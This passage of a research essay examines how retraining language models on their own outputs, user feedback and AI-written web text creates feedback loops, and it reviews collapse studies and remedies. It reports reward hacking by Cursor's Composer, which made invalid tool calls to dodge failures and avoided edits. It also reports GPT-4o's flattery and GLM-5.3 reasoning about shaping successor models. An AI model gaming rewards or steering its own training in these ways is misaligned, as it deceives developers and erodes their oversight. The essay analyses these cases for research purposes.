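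$$\alpha > \frac{\eta+\lambda}{0.41\,\eta}$$

With the main settings of $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the threshold for a spiral is an $\alpha$ of about 2.9, and the main runs use 4. The 20-point gap in the companion experiment is consistent with an $\alpha$ of 4 if people saw only a slight political difference between the models, but it implies an $\alpha$ of about 2 if they saw a difference twice as large. A spiral is therefore predicted only in the first case, and the experiment did not measure how large a difference people saw.

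Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would switch models in response to the differences that feedback creates. A person might choose Grok because of its owner and keep using it however feedback changed it. The models could still drift towards their audiences, but the drift would level off because each audience would stay the same. Commercial developers also disclose little about how much they train each model on its own users' feedback.

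### Code that programmers keep or reject

Coding assistants get a stronger signal than a thumbs-up, because programmers keep or discard the code. Cursor makes a code editor with two AI features. Tab suggests the next edit as the programmer types, and Composer carries out larger tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains the models behind these features on real use. Cursor tried the method on Tab first and found it "highly effective", though they give no figures for this.

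Cursor releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for obvious faults. Most of the training data therefore comes from the version the update replaces.

A programmer can accept or reject only the suggestions that appear on the screen, so Tab's model gets no label for a useful suggestion it withholds, just as a lender gets no repayment record for a good borrower it refuses. Unlike a lender, an editor could compare the withheld suggestion with the code the programmer goes on to type.

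Composer's training had a worse gap, because the model could influence whether a failure counted. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since it received no penalty for discarded examples.

Suppose a success earns one point, a failure loses one, and a discarded example scores zero. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt loses 0.4 points on average, so a broken request, which is discarded, scores better. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

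A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often sensible, but the reward didn't discourage Composer from asking too often, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring data and changed the reward, after which the share stabilised.

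This is among the clearest accounts of a deployed language model changing because of gaps in its own record. By avoiding an edit, Composer avoided a possible penalty, and the next version avoided more edits. The first three links appear to hold, although the evidence is Cursor's own description and a chart. To test the fourth, the company would have had to keep serving a frozen version to a random group of programmers over the same period. A change in programmers' requests could also have reduced the number of edits, but it would not explain why the new reward stopped the decline.

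Retraining on users' responses also had benefits. In an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. These figures measure the overall effect of the updates, so they can't rule out a harmful loop in some part of the model's behaviour.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when real people use the model. Cheating on a simulated test raises a model's score, but a programmer with a job to finish will notice that the code doesn't work. This argument is good when faults show up quickly. But Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security flaw that someone discovers months later would have counted as a success. The argument also assumes that users dislike what is bad for them, and the people who tested the flattering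 GPT-4o didn't dislike it.

### Models that learn from other models' answers

A model can also influence later training without any user's involvement. OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-4o update that it fine-tunes models on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". GitHub says it used larger models to generate training data for a small model that suggests edits in Copilot, its coding assistant. It used other models to grade the examples and filter out unhelpful ones.

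If a large model only trains a smaller one, its errors can spread but do not return to it. A loop requires a model's output to enter the training data of its own successor. The most complete public account of such a loop is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigates why the company's models had developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

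After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

OpenAI found that a reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures. It compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the signal scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training such mentions increased by almost the same proportion in answers without that personality.

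OpenAI then describes a loop in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became fine-tuning examples, and training on them strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

The first two links are well documented here, and the increase in GPT-5.5 would be expected if the other two also held. But OpenAI did not report a version of GPT-5.5 trained without the creature examples. GPT-5.5 also started training before the company had traced the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use and could explain the increase even if the recycled answers had no effect. To separate the effects of the reward and the recycled answers, OpenAI could train two copies with the same rewards and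 remove the creature examples from only one copy's data.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. The goblin habit was easy to detect because anyone can count a distinctive word. It would be harder to detect a tendency to leave out uncertainty or to prefer one kind of argument, because there is no single word to search for. If a model with such a tendency also graded the examples, it might give the highest scores to answers that shared it.

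So far, these loops have required no intention on the model's part. But Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will influence later models, apparently to protect goals it believes its developers want. They warn that a model could reason the same way to preserve goals its developers don't want, but they do not show that GLM-5.3 changed any successor.

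### Model collapse

The most widely known concern about retraining language models is that AI-written text will fill the web and degrade the models that learn from it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this degradation model collapse. A model first loses rare information. Eventually, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

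Sampling alone can cause the first stage. Suppose a rare word appears once in a text of 1,000 words, and a model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly generates a new 1,000-word text by drawing each word independently. The rare word has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear and the next model trains only on the new text, that model can never produce it. The word is lost permanently, as are the borrowers who drop out of the loan data after an unlucky year.

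Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which was very small even then. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, split the articles into short blocks, had the model write a continuation of each block, and trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for several generations.

The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations of the model were trained only on generated text, perplexity on real articles rose. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

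Later models produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also some strange passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues may have exaggerated the first effect by generating text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so would make the generated articles more predictable than real ones even after a single round.

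Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many prominent papers on collapse assume developers discard all earlier data after each round. In practice, developers keep old data and add to it. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and a version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If the original text stays in the collection, a rare word can become a smaller share of it but cannot disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) to argue that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

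Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse, but others disagreed because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues read the language-model experiment in a similar way. In an earlier version of the paper by Shumailov and colleagues, perplexity settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, and a lasting error like this is enough for the fourth link even if it stops growing.

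Collapse can also be very slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, for simple distributions, the number of training rounds before a word disappears from a model's output is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. A word that appeared 1,000 times would last about 1,000 rounds, even if the developer discarded all the old data each time. Rare words, and presumably rare facts and dialects, are therefore most at risk. Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat, although they reject the more catastrophic predictions.

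### How much of the web is AI-written

The experiments from 2024 had to assume how much AI-written text later models would encounter, but researchers have since measured how much there is on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, used the same archive. The company Graphite did too, and its results appear in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

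| Source | Pages covered | Share with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Over a third |
| Graphite, as reported by Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

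Much of the variation arises because the first two rows include many pages that predate ChatGPT. The difference between 24% and 10% is harder to explain. Bestvater and colleagues reported the lower figure even though they covered only English, where Visokay and colleagues found more AI text than in other languages.

The treatment of detection errors probably matters more. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues use the same detector and a second one for English, then correct for human text that the detectors flag and AI text that they miss. If a detector catches a share $s$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a share $w$ of human ones, and the true AI share is $p$, it will flag

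$$sp + w(1-p)$$

of all pages. In Pew's samples from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of pages. With $w$ at 1% and $p$ at 24%, it would flag 10% of pages only if it caught about 39% of the AI-written ones. That is a low rate, so the studies probably also differ in what they count. Visokay and colleagues include pages that AI only edited, while Bestvater and colleagues look for "significant signs" of AI authorship.

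The two studies agree that the share is rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite's figure has been level since early 2025, but it covers only new articles. The share of the whole web can keep growing while the share of new articles stays at half, because each year's pages are added to a mostly older archive where the share is lower.

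These measurements establish the first link, that language models have changed what the web contains. The second link, that new models are trained on some of this text, is very likely, because the web is the largest source of training text, but the amount is unknown. Developers filter their data, and how much AI-written text remains depends on which sites they prefer. Visokay and colleagues found AI-written text on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most-connected ones.

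People also choose which AI answers to publish and often edit them, so the AI text on the web is not a random sample of a model's output, whereas the collapse experiments trained models on random samples. This selection and editing could remove many errors, but it could also favour the claims and phrases that attract the most readers, whether or not they are accurate.

No published study has compared a frontier model trained on the current web with one trained on the same web without its AI-written pages, so the last two links remain untested outside the laboratory. The argument that developers keep their old data is convincing for knowledge that was already on the web in 2022, but less so for later events, which a model has to learn about from recent pages. Earlier models may have written a third to a half of those pages.

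## Which remedies carry over to frontier models?

A lender has to risk money on an applicant to find out whether its model was wrong about them. A language model developer has cheaper options, such as buying text, paying people to rate unusual answers, or keeping an archive of text from before ChatGPT. Researchers have studied versions of most of these remedies, but only with small models, simulated users or mathematics alone, so any conclusion about frontier models is an inference.

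### Adding outside data

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt uses "stable signal" to mean the part of an outcome that the model does not influence, such as the quality of a video. Hardt's main result is that retraining with a strong enough penalty on large predictions settles on predictions proportional to this signal, even if the model's own influence is much stronger. A platform that retrains this way may misjudge how long people will watch its videos, but it still ranks them correctly.

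The ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, a case Hardt also analyses. Suppose people would watch video A for 10 minutes and video B for 12 based on quality alone. If feedback doubles A's figure and raises B's by a quarter, the predictions settle at 20 and 15 minutes, and the worse video ranks first.

For language models, the stable signal is text that no earlier model influenced. Suppose a share $a$ of each new training set is fresh human text, and the latest model writes the rest. If $P^*$ is the probability of a particular next word in human text and $P_t$ is the current model's estimate, perfect training gives

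$$P_{t+1} = aP^* + (1-a)P_t$$

and the gap between the model and human text shrinks by the factor $1-a$ in each round. For example, people might follow a certain phrase with "tea" 40% of the time, while the model predicts 20%. With 10% fresh text, the next model predicts 22%. After 20 rounds, about 12% of the original gap remains, and the prediction is 37.6%.

This calculation assumes that developers discard each training set after using it. If they keep every set, old errors stay in the pool and the correction is much slower. The last column below follows from Hardt's formula for that case, assuming the starting pool is as large as each round's addition.

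| Fresh human share of each round's new data | Gap left after 20 rounds, old data discarded | Gap left after 20 rounds, old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 97% |
| 10% | 12% | 77% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 51% |
| 50% | under 0.001% | 24% |

Keeping old data is a drawback only if that data was wrong to begin with. A laboratory that starts with misleading ratings would recover slowly if it kept them all, but one that starts with accurate human text has no initial error to correct, and keeping the text protects against later errors.

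*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* tested the effect of keeping earlier data on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The first model in each series trained on simple children's stories and then generated a new collection of the same size. Later models got worse when each new collection replaced the old one, but did as well as the first model or better when it was added to the earlier stories.

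In another test, the researchers trained each model only on its predecessor's stories, but made each collection as large as the accumulated one. These models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original stories mattered and not just the amount of text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so those stories were real data only in the sense that the later models hadn't influenced them.

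Accumulation worked less well for a generator of face images. The generator's errors still increased, though more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses tended to disappear.

A laboratory can also limit what each model carries over from the previous one. *SIGMA* (2026) mixed real and generated text in every round of training and compared restarting from the same original model each time with continuing from the latest version. When training continued from the latest version, the models' output narrowed, and after about 20 rounds whole kinds of text began to disappear.

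### Small samples and unlabelled text

Hardt's equations assume unlimited data, so a rare word can't drop out by chance. They imply that a model trained only on its own output would never change, but real models trained this way deteriorate. The equations also require every context to remain in the data. If the fresh text contained no Welsh, it would not correct the model's errors in Welsh.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, allow for limited samples and for developers who can't tell which data a model produced. Their program estimates the centre and spread of a bell curve. Each round adds some real measurements and some values drawn from the program's current estimate. The program keeps all the data and treats real and generated values alike.

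They prove that the estimate converges to the truth if any fixed share of the new data is real. However, it converges slowly if the generated share $s$ is above half. The mean squared error of the estimated centre then shrinks in proportion to

$$N^{-2(1-s)}$$

where $N$ is the total amount of data. When less than half is generated, doubling the data roughly halves the error, as it would with real data alone. Halving the error takes four times the data if 75% is generated, 32 times at 90%, and about $10^{15}$ times at 99%.

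This result may not carry over to language, because people select and edit what they publish, and AI-written text comes from many different models. If it did, new English articles would be close to the threshold, since Graphite estimates that AI writes about half of them.

The result also suggests that filtering out AI-written text brings only a limited gain, even with a perfect detector, when less than half of the data is generated. But with 90–95% generated data and a million samples, perfect detection helped about as much as multiplying the effective number of real samples by 1,000.

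*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It shows that, in a regression model, as little as 1% synthetic data can prevent larger training sets from improving performance. Both results can be right if the synthetic data here stay equally flawed, whereas the generated data in the models of Hardt and of Turgeman and Tirer improve as the model does. If 1% of the text always comes from the same flawed source, a model that fits the mixture perfectly keeps 1% of that source's error, however much text it is trained on. Old AI-written pages that stay on the web might have this effect.

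Average performance can also hide the loss of rare cases. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on small mixtures of fresh and generated images. In one test with clothing images, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of typical-looking bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Similarly, a laboratory that only counted answers in Welsh could miss a decline in the quality of the Welsh.

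### Choosing which answers people rate

A developer can explore without giving its users bad answers by showing unusual ones to paid raters instead. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of one way to choose those answers. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks then predict which answer a rater would prefer in each possible pair, and the rater compares the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

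In one of the prompts, the model must classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. It would learn almost nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so the method pairs "positive" with "Neutral" instead.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard method that used 200,000. Exploration explains only part of the gain, because the new method also kept updating the model and comparing its latest answers, while the standard method collected every comparison on the original model's answers. The thousandfold gain at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. A larger model simulated the raters and also judged the results, so the gain might be smaller with human raters.

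*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adapts Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds to the same task, but favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Such pairs could make clear training examples, although the method relies on predictions that may be wrong.

These methods only choose among answers the model already writes. If it never produces a certain kind of answer, raters never see one, and the data still contain no ratings for that kind. Asghari and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of ratings needed, and did not test whether exploration made later models depend less on earlier models' choices.

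### Why the probability of a whole text is a poor weight

Language models calculate a probability for every token they write, so a laboratory could log the propensity of a whole answer by multiplying these together. It could then weight old answers to suit a new model by dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, but these weights become extreme for long answers.

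Suppose the new model gives every token in a 500-token answer a 2% higher probability than the old model did. The answer's weight is then $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000. If every probability is 2% lower instead, the weight is about 0.00004. A few answers could therefore outweigh all the others, even though the two models differ only slightly on each token.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the weight on competition maths problems by comparing a model's behaviour before and after it received feedback on its first attempt. The weight's logarithm averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, which corresponds to a weight of about $10^{62}$.

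The probability of a text also depends on its exact wording. "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop will open at nine" give the same information, but their probabilities can differ. Weighting could treat common advice as a rare decision just because the model phrased it unusually.

Some methods reduce the weight by taking its $T$th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. In the example, this turns 20,000 into 1.02. But a 50-token answer with the same 2% difference per token would also get 1.02, although its true weight is only 2.7. *VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) both identify this bias. *ReSPO* instead applies the same adjustment to the full weight at every length, which improves stability but also introduces some bias.

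Another approach is to weight groups of similar sentences. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a system to choose instructions for a language model that writes film descriptions. The method uses a user's response to one description as evidence about similar ones. They report a fivefold improvement in an experiment with a full language model, but the system learned only which instruction to choose and did not change the language model itself. Grouping could also be dangerous where a small difference in wording changes the meaning, as between "take with alcohol" and "do not take with alcohol".

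Developers use people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. As the chatbot changes, its answers become less like the ones the raters saw, and the predictions become less reliable. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) corrected the preference data by giving more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current chatbot would be more likely to write. They then retrained the reward model without new ratings.

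In tests, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat a reference summary 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% with a standard method. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the summaries.

The weighting probably accounts for only part of this gain. To keep the weights stable, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into 1.02. They also changed a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to an earlier version. In a separate comparison that ran each version once, the penalty change alone raised the success rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

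The correction also requires the original model's probability for every answer in the data, which a laboratory may not have if the answers came from several models. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but an answer with a chance of one in $10^{50}$ will never appear in the log, so in practice its probability might as well be zero.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) described the usual remedy as collecting fresh ratings after some rounds of training. The later work on weighting does not yet offer a good substitute.

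### Holdouts and earlier models

To measure the effect of user ratings on a frontier model, a laboratory would have to train a second version without them and give it to a random group of users. Excluding only that group's ratings from training would reveal little, because those users would still talk to a model trained on everyone else's ratings. Since ratings enter only in the later stages of training, the laboratory would not have to train the second version from scratch, but it would have to maintain both versions.

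A frozen earlier model is more useful for checking a chatbot than a news site, because flattery does not go out of date as news does. The laboratory can give both versions of the chatbot the same prompts at any time. If flattery rose from 5% to 7.3% of answers, as in the invented chatbot's first round, the laboratory could probably detect the change by checking about 1,700 answers from each version. Unlike a tax audit or a home visit, this check would not intrude on anyone, provided the prompts were not private. However, it would not show whether a feedback loop had caused the change.

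The choice of raters matters too. Users who tried the flattering GPT-4o update liked it, so a separate group of users would probably have rated it just as highly. Independent raters could instead check whether an answer was true, or whether its advice still seemed good a month later.

After the episode, OpenAI said that problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and consider an optional early-testing phase for some models, though volunteers may be unusually keen on new models. OpenAI had already said it would refine its training to steer models away from flattery.

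These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice a bad model before release. They don't remove the feedback loop, and the company did not commit to dropping thumbs ratings as a reward or to keeping a version trained without them.

OpenAI showed that a laboratory can reverse an update quickly by restoring the earlier model in about 24 hours. A company that has kept an earlier model and its training data can also start again from those after a collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, which may be true of the collapsed model itself.

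### What system cards disclose

Outsiders have little information about how far laboratories use these remedies. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's training and testing. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the training data as publicly available web content, datasets from public and private sources, and "synthetic data generated by other models". Anthropic also says it removed duplicates and used classification to filter the data.

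The list has no separate entry for users' conversations or ratings, gives no proportions, and doesn't identify the "other models". If they include earlier versions of Claude, the second link holds for these models, because a model's output enters its successor's training. Otherwise, other models' errors could spread to Claude without forming a loop.

### Choosing, checking and grading

Developers have much more control over their data than lenders do. OpenAI could filter creature words out of its training data, but a lender can't obtain missing repayment records by editing its files. This control helps less if a model does the filtering. A filter that underrates text in a minority dialect would discard it, and the next model would learn less about that dialect. If the developers then filtered with that model, it might discard even more. This is an inference, as no laboratory appears to have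 published a test of it.

Computers can also check some of a model's outputs. A proof checker gives the same verdict whichever model wrote the proof, so training on proofs that pass adds information from outside the loop. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found a similar benefit with an image generator. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own images for 40 rounds. The generated digits deteriorated badly without a filter, but became clearer when an outside verifier selected the images.

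Checking answers by computer can still leave selective labels, because a model that never solves a certain kind of problem gets no correct solutions to learn from. A laboratory can explore by letting the model try each problem more times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 independent attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and 500 have a 99% chance. The extra attempts use computing power but don't harm anyone. However, many questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer that a computer can check.

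Laboratories often use models to grade answers to those questions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI graders preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. For vague or jargon-heavy answers, their preferences differed from people's more than half the time.

Retraining could amplify such a preference. Suppose half of a model's answers are structured. The model writes two answers to each prompt, a grader picks one, and the next model is trained to imitate the chosen answers. If the grader picks the structured answer 89.5% of the time when only one of the two is structured, the share of structured answers rises from 50% to 70% after one round, 86% after two and 96% after three.

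Adding 10% human-written answers, half of them structured, would barely help, because the share of structured answers would still settle at about 93%. To hold that share at 60%, human answers would have to make up about 65% of the training data. In Hardt's mixture, 10% was enough because the rest of the data copied the model faithfully, whereas here the grader pushes the data toward structure every round.

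A laboratory could use a different model as the grader, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces these biases to reward models' training data, so graders trained on similar data may share them. People could instead rate a random sample of all the answers, much as tax agencies audit some returns at random. The sample would include answers the grader rejected, so the ratings would show how good those answers were.
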